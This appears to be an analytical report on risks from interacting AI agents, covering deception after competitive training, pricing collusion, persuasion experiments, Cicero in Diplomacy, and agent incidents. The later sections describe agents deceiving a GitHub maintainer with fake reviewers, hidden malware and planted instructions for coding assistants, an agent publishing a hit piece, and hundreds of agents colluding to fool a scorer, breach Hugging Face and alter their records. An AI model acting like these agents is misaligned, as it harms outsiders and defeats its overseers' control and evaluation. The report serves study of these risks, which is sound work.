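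| Job and model | Wins against the untrained version | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

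Deception rose in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, a material the product description did not mention. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements also increased, from 26.7 to 29.9 per cent for Qwen and from 23.0 to 25.0 per cent for Llama.

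El and Zou's headline figures overstate the trade-off between competitive success and honesty. The 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation on social media is Qwen's increase from 1.7 to 4.8 posts in a hundred. They also pair a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training. Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation.

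Deception can't explain most of the gain in sales, either. Llama's pitches won 5.9 more contests in every hundred, but only about 0.3 more in every hundred were deceptive. Even if every additional false pitch had turned a loss into a win, the other 5.6 wins would need another explanation, unless GPT-4o missed a lot of exaggeration. A company could probably discard false pitches before training and keep nearly all of the gain. On social media, where Qwen won 7.5 more contests and produced 3.1 more false posts in every hundred, discarding false posts might lose more of the gain.

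The experiment is also less about rivalry than it appears, because the "competitor" during training was another message from the same model. A monopolist that wanted better advertisements could use the same method and get the same false claims. Competition matters because it gives companies a reason to use the method and to neglect checking the results. If customers then abandon the more careful sellers, the market selects for deception, much as Hendrycks predicts in his argument from natural selection.

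Using simulated customers is a weakness because GPT-4o mini may like things in a sales pitch that people don't. El and Zou checked this for Llama's sales pitches by asking people which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy. People preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent, almost the same as the simulated rate. Nobody had to spend money, and the test did not cover elections or social media. It also doesn't show that people preferred the new pitches because of their false claims.

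### Evidence from real markets

The best real-world evidence of algorithmic collusion comes from German petrol stations. Lee notes that in local markets with two stations, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. That pattern is more consistent with programs reacting to each other than with software simply finding a more profitable price.

*Institutional AI* (2026) points out that automatic repricing is also common on Amazon, so much of the competition there is between programs. Lee cites a study that found price movements on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion. Another study found that prices rise for all sellers when some can update theirs faster than others. This could happen without collusion, because a slow seller gains little from a price cut if a faster rival will match it immediately.

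Fish and colleagues cite research on AI pricing in general, which found that markups, the amount firms charge above cost, grew faster at firms that adopted it. Those firms may differ from the rest in other ways, so this is at best weak evidence that AI pricing was the cause. Language models have only recently begun to set prices. Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu as adopters of generative AI pricing tools, but we can't tell from adoption alone what happened to prices.

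In real markets, high prices also attract new sellers. These pricing games leave out that defence because they fix the number of sellers. If eight agents agree to charge 20 for something that costs 10, a ninth could charge 15 and take most of the customers. The defence is weaker where entering the market is slow or expensive, as it is for airlines, and it disappears if the newcomer's agent joins the agreement.

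Customers may soon have agents of their own. *Institutional AI* describes work by Affonso (2026) in which a shopping platform and its sellers learned complementary ways to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents. This harmed customers even though the platform and the sellers had no agreement. The buyers in such a market are language models, so El and Zou's simulated customers would represent them fairly realistically.

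## Agents that persuade people

An agent that persuades a person can get them to do things they are able or allowed to do, such as approve a payment, reveal a password or accept a change to a program. Strict limits on an agent's own permissions therefore protect less if it can talk to someone with broader permissions.

Persuasion makes an agent more dangerous in this way only if the agent is good at it and uses it without being asked. There is strong evidence that AI systems can persuade people when told to, but the evidence that agents do so on their own comes from a few incidents.

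### Cicero and the game of Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control the European powers before the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres. A player needs 18 to win. There are no dice, and two equally strong units block each other, so an attack on a defended position needs support from another unit, which often belongs to a rival. Players negotiate in private before each turn, but their promises are not binding, and everyone reveals their written orders at once.

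Meta's Cicero was the first AI system to play the full game, including the negotiation, about as well as strong human players. Bakhtin, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning*. It linked planning to conversation in four steps:

1. A model trained on human games predicted each player's next moves from the board and the conversation so far.
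2. A planning program looked for better moves, without straying too far from how people play. It chose orders for Cicero and orders that Cicero wanted the other player to give.
3. A language model, also trained on human games, wrote a message that fitted those orders.
4. Filters removed nonsense, along with messages likely to hurt Cicero's position, such as one warning a player of an attack.

Cicero repeated the process as replies came in. A message could therefore change its plan as well as the other player's.

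Meta entered Cicero anonymously in an online league, where it played 40 games against 82 people. It scored 25.8 per cent on average, while its opponents averaged 12.4 per cent. It ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than one game. During the games, no one sent a message suggesting they had recognised it as a machine.

Whether Cicero deceived those players is disputed. Meta said it had trained the system to be largely honest, in that each message was supposed to match Cicero's plans at the time. On this view, a broken promise was a change of plan. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) disagreed in *AI deception*, citing a game in which Cicero played France. Cicero agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, promised to defend England there, and then told Germany that it was ready to attack.

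That sequence is hard to describe as a change of plan. Meta's defence also leaves out the last filter, which could mislead a player just by holding back true sentences. But Cicero doesn't seem to have won because of deception. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) had people play two dozen further games against it. They concluded that its strategy was excellent but that it was still worse than people at deceiving and persuading.

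Cicero could only play Diplomacy, but general-purpose language models can now play it from a written description of the board. In 2025 the media company Every ran games between such models. OpenAI's o3 won most often, partly by misleading its allies. It drew Claude Opus 4 into a coalition by promising a four-way draw, which the rules did not allow. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) reports that even a fairly small model finished games reliably without special training. Because these games were between models, they don't show how well the models would persuade people.

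### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested persuasion of people directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint that first appeared in June 2026. In four experiments, an AI or a human tried to persuade 6,923 people over 18,978 conversations. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

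In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with an AI or a human, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. The chats typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic.

The AI persuaders were leading models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, instructed to persuade by providing information. They raised agreement by about 13 points more than the control conversation did. The table shows how the human persuaders compared.

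| Human persuaders | Preparation | Points gained over control | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 conversations in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research, plus practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |

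All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best. They earned a bonus for each conversation based on how well they did against the AI, and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, see its instructions, and look up what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and made 54 per cent more factual claims. Their results rose by one point, which could be chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points in that experiment. None of the 275 people tested as persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average.

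The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited its replies to about 55 words and slowed each one to about 92 seconds. It normally wrote 294 words per reply and began almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Over a whole conversation, the AI normally wrote roughly 1,900 words and a coached debater wrote fewer than 300.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of checkable claims explains most of the difference. The AI made about 37 per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. The explanation is plausible, but nobody varied the number of claims on its own. The limit on the AI changed length, speed and content together, and the AI may also have been more persuasive at full speed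 because people had less time to think of objections.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were wrong (correlation 0.05). If people can't tell which claims are false, a developer who trains a model on whatever persuades them, as in the sales-pitch experiment, can't rely on them to penalise false claims.

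### Donations, and how long the effects last

Persuading people to give money is harder than changing their answers on a survey. In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked with Claude Opus 4.6, talked with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, or discussed an unrelated subject with an AI.

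Compared with the unrelated conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, which is the basis for the claim that the AI was more than three times as effective. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The AI's lead of 14.7 pence is much more certain, with a plausible range of 11.3 to 18.1 pence. Most of that lead came from larger gifts, since the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers.

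Most of the change in opinion did not last. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated the proposals again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, people who had talked to the AI or to a canvasser did not give a detectably larger share of a new £1 bonus than the control group.

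How long persuasion lasts matters a great deal for a political campaign, which needs voters to stay persuaded until polling day or has to keep talking to them. It matters much less for an agent that wants someone to open a file or approve a change, because the effect only has to last a minute and the person may be unable to undo the result after changing their mind.

The experiments have other limits. The participants had signed up for online surveys and were willing to chat with a stranger for 15 minutes. The canvassers could communicate only by text. A friend or a family doctor might be more persuasive than any of the strangers tested. The largest possible sacrifice was £1.

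Each participant also heard only one side of a question. The AI and the debaters competed to be more persuasive, but they never answered each other in front of the same person. In an election or a boardroom, an opponent could point out which of the 37 claims were wrong. The experiments therefore show how much an AI can persuade people who hear no reply, and the effect may be smaller when an opponent can respond.

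### Fake colleagues on GitHub

Every AI in those experiments persuaded people because researchers told it to, but AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents that began doing so on their own. In July 2026, AISI was testing seven models on two simulated computer networks, where an agent had to complete a hacking challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and given the agents open access to the internet. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

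The most serious sequence began when a Mythos 5 agent noticed that a real developer's email address used a domain it had also found in the records of its test environment (SC Media, *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, 2026). The agent mistakenly concluded that infecting the developer's public software, a network scanner called myNetwork, would give it control of a machine in the test. But it couldn't change the software without a maintainer's approval.

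The agent opened an account on GitHub, which hosted the project, and submitted an update with hidden malware. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to help with, posted a warning. The agent edited the code to look harmless and argued with him. It then created a second account to pose as an independent reviewer. According to a summary of its reasoning in AISI's technical report, reproduced in Willison (2026), the agent planned to wait a few minutes so that the comment "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated".

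The agent also wrote to two developers under invented names and sent them malicious files, trying to get login details that would let it approve the update itself. It hid instructions for AI coding assistants in a bug report. One agent left public messages offering to work with others, and this kind of recruitment went much further in the attack on Hugging Face.

All of these attempts failed. Demir told Reuters that he had thought the agent was human "because it was clearly lying to me", according to NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*. SC Media reports that the two accounts made him doubt himself, but he ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer refused the update. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

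Unlike the participants in the persuasion experiments, who had to judge a stream of claims during a conversation, Demir could stop reading and run the program. His test was risky because it briefly gave the agent access to the isolated environment. Still, it suggests that people can resist a very persuasive system when they have time and another way to check the facts.

One refusal is less reassuring if an agent can try many people. If one maintainer in 50 would have accepted the update, an agent that tried 35 unconnected projects would have about an even chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.51). Public warnings such as Demir's reduce that chance by putting other maintainers on guard, which may be why the agent worked so hard to discredit him.

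### Why the agent turned to deception

No person directed this agent's campaign. AISI says it never told the agent to deceive anyone and that the agent was trying to complete its task. The agent's reasoning about when to post the fake review is unusually direct evidence that it chose deception as a means to complete that task. Transcripts usually show only what an agent did, so people have to guess why.

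AISI's mistakes contributed to this behavior. In some runs, it gave agents working on the harder network the instructions for the easier one, so the agents wrongly concluded that no permitted solution existed. An agent that thinks it has no permitted way to finish has more reason to look for a forbidden one. The mistakes can't be the whole explanation, because agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had what they needed.

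Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets, given their open internet access and the missing filters. Those conditions explain why the agent could reach GitHub and why nothing blocked the malware, but they explain less well why the agent invented a colleague. The lack of an instruction to leave real people alone matters more for that. AISI had not thought such an instruction necessary for models trained to behave well.

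It is also unclear whether the agent knew that the people were real. Its reasoning sometimes referred to the real world and at other times treated everything as part of the test. If it thought Demir was a character in an exercise, the incident is weaker evidence that it is willing to deceive real people. But the danger to Demir would have been the same, because malware works the same way regardless of what the agent believes about its target.

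### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In an earlier case outside the laboratory, in February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project requires that a human understand any new code, and because he had set the task aside for beginners to learn on.

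The agent replied with a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh by name. He recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent searched his past contributions and personal information, then accused him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. The agent invented some of the details. It later apologised. The post persuaded some people. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked to its blog rather than to his account or the full discussion.

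The main evidence of how much a person directed the attack is an anonymous statement by the agent's operator. The operator said that they had set the agent up as a social experiment, to find and fix bugs in scientific software and write a blog about it. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. The operator said that they rarely sent more than ten words at a time, typically "you respond, dont ask me", and that they neither ordered the attack nor read it before it appeared. Taken literally, one sentence of the statement means that they *did* tell the agent what to say, but the most likely explanation is that they accidentally left out the word "not".

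The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to let humans or AI intimidate it, but also not to be an asshole. The agent could edit this file, and the operator claimed not to know when the line "Don't stand down" had appeared. The agent's combativeness may therefore have come partly from a person and partly from its own revisions.

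Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, a 20 per cent chance that an operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. He reports that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the post eight hours into that period, which makes a human typist unlikely. But the operator could have sent the agent a short order at any time, and no outsider has seen the messages between them.

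His estimate of 75 per cent seems reasonable for the writing of the post, but the operator's responsibility is a separate question. The operator made a public quarrel fairly likely by telling the agent to push back, letting it publish without review and answering its questions with "you respond". The operator also left it running for six days after the post appeared.

It is less clear that the agent was trying to persuade anybody to accept its code. Shambaugh describes the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting it, and discusses it alongside experiments on blackmail. But unlike a blackmailer, who holds back the damaging material until the victim refuses, the agent published straight away and set no condition for taking the post down. In the passages Shambaugh quotes, the agent argues that projects should judge code on its merits. This fits a campaign to change the policy, but the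 passages also read like retaliation. Without the agent's reasoning, there is no way to tell which it was.

### How often agents choose to persuade

Together, the two cases make it hard to argue that unrequested persuasion is only theoretical, though each has a different weakness. AISI has transcripts that show why its agent created a false reviewer, but the agent was working under conditions that ordinary users don't get. The matplotlib agent was in ordinary use, but its motives and even its independence are uncertain.

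These cases are weak evidence of how common such behaviour is. The two GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent. That rate would be a poor estimate of how often it deceives people, because most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and some of the others, such as opening a test machine to the internet, involved no persuasion. The matplotlib case can't be turned into a rate. By Shambaugh's account, people had installed this kind of software on hundreds of thousands of computers, but nobody knows how many of those agents had a request refused, or what they did next.

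AISI (2026) later reported, on 28 September, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carries out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Supply-chain attacks, like the one on myNetwork, target software that other people depend on, but an agent can attempt one without persuading anyone.

A better test would give agents the same difficult task with and without a permitted solution, and with and without an instruction not to deceive outsiders. AISI thinks clearer prompts of this kind might help, and they are worth trying because they take little effort. But in one market experiment, telling agents not to collude made no difference. An agent that talks to maintainers also still needs one of them to be willing to run the code first.

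## Agents that cooperate: the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 rarely tried to persuade people, but they often persuaded one another. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to take a hacking test. Each had its own task, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a shared message space, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 took part in the attack.

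Two reports on the incident appeared on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's report covers its own systems and its response. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, and the third is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They traced messages to the agents that wrote them and examined the agents' reasoning. Their report contains much more about why the agents cooperated.

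### From a request for help to an attack

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent has to break into a program through a specific flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The test's developers estimate that in 30 to 40 per cent of the programs, the flaw does not allow this. An agent given such a task can only fail or cheat. Some of OpenAI's agents had budgets large enough to keep trying for days.

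An agent that could not find a way to use its flaw had noticed that other agents were using the same store of software packages. On the evening of 8 July, it left a message there asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. When one agent found them, it reasoned, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board."

The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, which led them to expect an automated scorer that would check each agent's transcript and fail any agent that had got its flag by the wrong route. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag, because its transcript now contained the evidence. They spent the next few days looking for a way to fool this scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so any of them could have passed by handing in the flag.

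The agents turned to Hugging Face because they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs with clues about the scorer. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to get data from the company's servers. Another reproduced it and posted the result, and hundreds dropped their other projects to join in. Over these days, agents went outside OpenAI's boundaries, entered systems they had no permission to use and altered some records of their own actions. According to OpenAI, agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

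Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time. By then all eleven of the attack's main coordinators were inactive. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but they don't know which. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July.

The agents had used a message board before. In May, an agent in training needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI missed several warning signs before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June, for example, staff traced unusual activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised board, and the on-call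 team advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July, the agents' traffic brought down the shared software store, and OpenAI erased the messages when it replaced the store. The agents were communicating again within a day of the tests resuming.

### Why sharing made sense

In the simulated fishery, every ton of fish one agent took left less for the others. On the message board, agents could share a discovery without using it up. A general way to fool the scorer would have helped every agent that had an impossible task, and one agent passing did not make the others less likely to pass. Even a fairly selfish agent had reason to post what it knew if that encouraged others to do the same.

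The board also let every agent benefit from one agent's luck. Suppose 100 agents each have a 1 per cent chance of finding a way into some system. If they can't communicate, one of them gets in on average. If they share whatever they find, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, and then all 100 can get in. The average number with access rises from 1 to 63, although no agent has become better at hacking.

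Anthropic's experiment with a cooperative bug search supports the same conclusion. A group of 45 agents made 266 findings, against 21 in the comparison, but the two were similarly efficient within the same code. The group's advantage therefore seems to have come mostly from covering more code rather than from searching each part better.

It is harder to say how much cooperation added at Hugging Face. OpenAI attributes the main chain of break-ins to an instance of one model, so a few agents may have done most of the damage while hundreds repeated their steps. Wijk and colleagues also found it difficult to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. The agents never found a general way past the scorer during the period investigated. But the attack depended on sharing at several points. Agents posted login details for others to use, and the agent that first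 ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers joined a project others had begun.

Sharing also spread mistakes. A newcomer with an impossible task might have passed by working out its flag and submitting it. Instead, it read on the board that the scorer was strict and would not accept the flag alone. Agents also warned newcomers not to look at their flags, to keep them from being poisoned. Hundreds of agents accepted the same wrong belief, and the more they cooperated, the more work they based on it.

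### Recruitment and sacrifice

Some experiments could help the group only if an agent risked failing its own task. One kind collected information about how OpenAI scored a task. Scoring happened only after the agent had submitted its work and shut down, so the information could reach the board but the agent would never see it, and a malfunction could make the agent fail. In another kind, an agent tried to crash the program it had to break into, to see whether an easier version would replace it. If none did, the agent could not get the original back.

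Suppose an agent has a 5 per cent chance of passing its task. Running an experiment would end that chance but make each of 300 other agents 0.1 percentage points more likely to pass. On average, the group would gain 0.3 passes and lose 0.05. An agent that cares about the group should volunteer to run the experiment, but one that cares only about its own task should refuse unless it already has no chance of passing.

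The board's most active early coordinator assigned long-running agents to find others that had little budget left and persuade them to run experiments. These recruiters stressed how many agents would benefit, and they told poisoned agents that they had nothing to lose.

One agent, KAM1196A, had promised to run such an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told KAM1196A that it was poisoned and that the result "saves hundreds", and asked it to "please honor commit". In its reasoning, KAM1196A weighed a gut feeling against throwing away its remaining budget, then decided that fairness and the benefit to others came first. Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

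Another agent had a very large budget left, which made the sacrifice harder to justify. After others urged it to go ahead, it concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

That conclusion was wrong. OpenAI did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so a poisoned agent could still pass by submitting it, and so could the agents it was trying to save. If the poisoned agent instead ran the experiment and lost its task, it gave up a nearly certain pass for information that nobody needed. The recruiters do not seem to have been lying, since they believed in the scorer too. But their appeals worked as manipulation often does, by convincing an agent that it had already lost what it was about to give up.

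On 9 July, one agent urged another to try an action that might permanently crash the second agent. The second agent announced the experiment and never reported back. Over the next ten minutes, the others concluded that the loss was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test. They were more careful with such experiments afterwards.

Agents could also refuse to take part. The agent that had first proposed collecting information after submission prepared its own version of the experiment, but cancelled it minutes before submitting its work because it decided that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit. This suggests that the agents had not given up their own goals for the group's. They would often help at some risk to themselves, but they kept weighing that risk against what they might gain.

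### Coordinators, holds and vetoes

About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects so that the work could continue after the founder's budget ran out. The newcomer became the coordinator that later assigned the recruiters. It reasoned, "We should build [a way to delegate], not own everything."

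The coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, about 10 per cent of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, 9 had at some point received an assignment that led back to the coordinator.

The early coordinator was still far from commanding the group. About 90 per cent of assignments came from other agents, and different coordinators led the attack on Hugging Face. The early coordinator took some interest because it hoped the company's systems might be connected to the test, but it seemed to lose interest when others found no connection. Since agents could take over one another's work and start their own projects, stopping one coordinator early would probably have slowed the group without ending its work.

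The agents also developed rules for shared equipment. A file could have an "owner", the only agent allowed to change it. Any agent could post a "hold" asking others to wait, or a "veto" against a proposal. In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared while its owner was unresponsive. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the ownership rule. It looked up what the team had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, received no objections and restored the file, for which the owner later thanked it.

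These rules often failed. One agent proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. Nobody answered in time, so it went ahead. Another issued a hold, then found that its shared files had changed anyway, so its next job would run the wrong program. It suspected that someone reckless or malicious had changed them.

In Anthropic's turf war, the same suspicion led to sabotage. On the OpenAI board, the angry agent planned to restore the files and post a veto. It had a place to complain and shared a project with whoever had made the change, while the agents in the turf war had neither at first. Either difference could explain the outcome, and so could the fact that the agents ran on different companies' models. Still, the comparison fits the idea that agents fight less when they share an aim and can talk.

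Anyone on the board could post under any name, and on 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an action by mistake. A different agent worried that someone might be doing this on purpose. The agents responded with cryptographic signatures, which let a reader check that a message comes from whoever first claimed a name. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had posted the keys needed to check their signatures, and they had sent 429 signed messages. The signatures only helped if agents checked them, and at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without doing so.

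The agents had many of the social abilities that prevent conflict. They negotiated, remembered who was doing what, apologised for errors and dealt with a problem of trust. These abilities helped hundreds of agents break into a company's systems without getting in each other's way.

### Why nearly all of them joined

Wijk and colleagues looked separately at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90 per cent quickly joined the attack. These 533 were not typical of the agents that OpenAI had launched, because they had found the board and stayed there, where most of the talk was about cheating. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were 3.5 per cent of the total. Most of the rest never came across the board, so the fact that they didn't join the attack doesn't show that they had scruples.

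The investigators also had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason in the agent's own reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
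| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to break into | 25 |
| Helping its peers or the group | 21 |

Most agents seem to have joined because they thought the attack might help them pass. Only a quarter mentioned an assignment, and about a fifth mentioned helping others. The figures are rough because the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully. An agent's stated reasons may also leave out things that influenced it.

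The two reports differ on the agents' main motive. OpenAI says that the agents were trying to steal solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think that most of them wanted to understand the scorer. That was the primary motive for about 60 per cent of the sample, and about 30 per cent mainly wanted solutions or records of other attempts, though the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The order of events supports Wijk and colleagues' reading, because the agents had known how to produce their flags since the first night and would have had little use for stolen ones.

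Many agents knew they had no permission to do this. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one reasoned. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". The second reason is social and could apply to every agent on the board. Each agent that joined gave the next one more evidence that joining was normal, even if all of them had the same doubts.

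Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part because it saw that another agent had probably uploaded harmful datasets to Hugging Face and judged this to be malicious. A second agent found that it could delete or restart machines at Hugging Face and chose not to for ethical reasons, but it kept using login details that it had no right to use. Up to about 50 of the 533 agents did not join quickly, though many of them may have been busy with something else rather than refusing.

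The group did stop one form of deception. An agent that had gained access to an email account considered writing to a researcher for permission to see a private dataset, and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means tricking a person into giving access, and the first agent dropped it. The objector was apparently the same agent that had found the way into Hugging Face's servers, so it was willing to break into a company's systems but not to deceive one of their users, as the agent with the invented GitHub reviewer had been.

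No agent told a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it, but none tried. Some thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. A few took their concerns to the board instead, including one that asked for urgent containment after it saw a private key exposed. Agents have reported cheating in other settings, but these agents treated the group that was cheating as the authority to complain to.

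### A danger without much rivalry

The attack shows that agents do not need rivals to become dangerous. Their instructions did not conflict, and no agent gained by another's failure. Budgets ran out and shared files could hold only one version at a time, but this scarcity caused only small disputes. The recruiters even used the limited budgets as a reason to help, since an agent near the end of its budget had less to lose.

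The agents' goals conflicted with people's goals. OpenAI wanted to measure whether the agents could do the tasks honestly, but the agents were trying to pass even if they couldn't do them honestly. Hugging Face wanted to protect its data. The better the agents colluded, the more serious these conflicts became.

Measures against rivalry would therefore have done little here. In the turf war, agents caused less damage once they understood that their rivals meant no harm. In the ExploitGym runs, agents understood each other's goals almost at once, which let them work together. Better social abilities would probably have made this group more effective. Social abilities help outsiders only if agents also use them on the outsiders' behalf, as the agent that vetoed the email did.

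### Rival explanations

Shared aims explain why cooperation was worthwhile, but other causes may explain why it went so far.

OpenAI found that no model had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A task that no model had solved was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. This is strong evidence that agents turned to the board because their tasks were hopeless. The developers estimate that a larger share of the programs, 30 to 40 per cent, are impossible to break into as intended. If both figures are right, agents must have got correct answers to some impossible tasks in some other way.

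But an impossible task explains only why an agent looks for a way to cheat. If the agents had remained isolated, many would have cheated separately. They had to communicate to form a single project with recruiters and vetoes.

**A persistent model.** About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says this model primarily drove the incident. OpenAI had trained the model to be highly persistent, and the company's technical report says that the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to reach the board.

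Persistence could have this effect without making an agent more willing to misbehave at any given moment. Long runs may simply have given agents more time to discover the board out of ordinary curiosity. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of discovering it each hour has about a 10 per cent chance of doing so within ten hours and a 52 per cent chance within three days.

The 95 per cent is also weaker evidence about the model than it looks, because it depends on how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched. The remaining 5 per cent or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released OpenAI model, though without some of its usual safeguards. These agents also used the board and took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues add that improvised boards have appeared in incidents with other companies' agents, so the research model may have had an unusually strong form of a more common tendency.

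**Training to collaborate.** The research model's training was also meant to make it better at working with other agents. OpenAI gives its leading models an official tool for dividing work among a few helpers, and it believes the models carried this habit over to unapproved channels. In one of the training runs behind the research model, the rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. Training rewarded some of this behaviour because it helped agents succeed.

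Shared aims explain why agents posted discoveries, but they explain less well why some agents risked their own tasks. Wijk, Cotra and colleagues conclude that the agents had a general inclination to help their "peers", which is the most serious challenge to an explanation based on shared aims alone. If they are right, training may have created this inclination. An agent that has learned to help its teammates might treat a stranger's request as an instruction, even when it gains nothing by complying. One researcher raised this possibility with the investigators, whose agreement with OpenAI did not allow them to pursue it.

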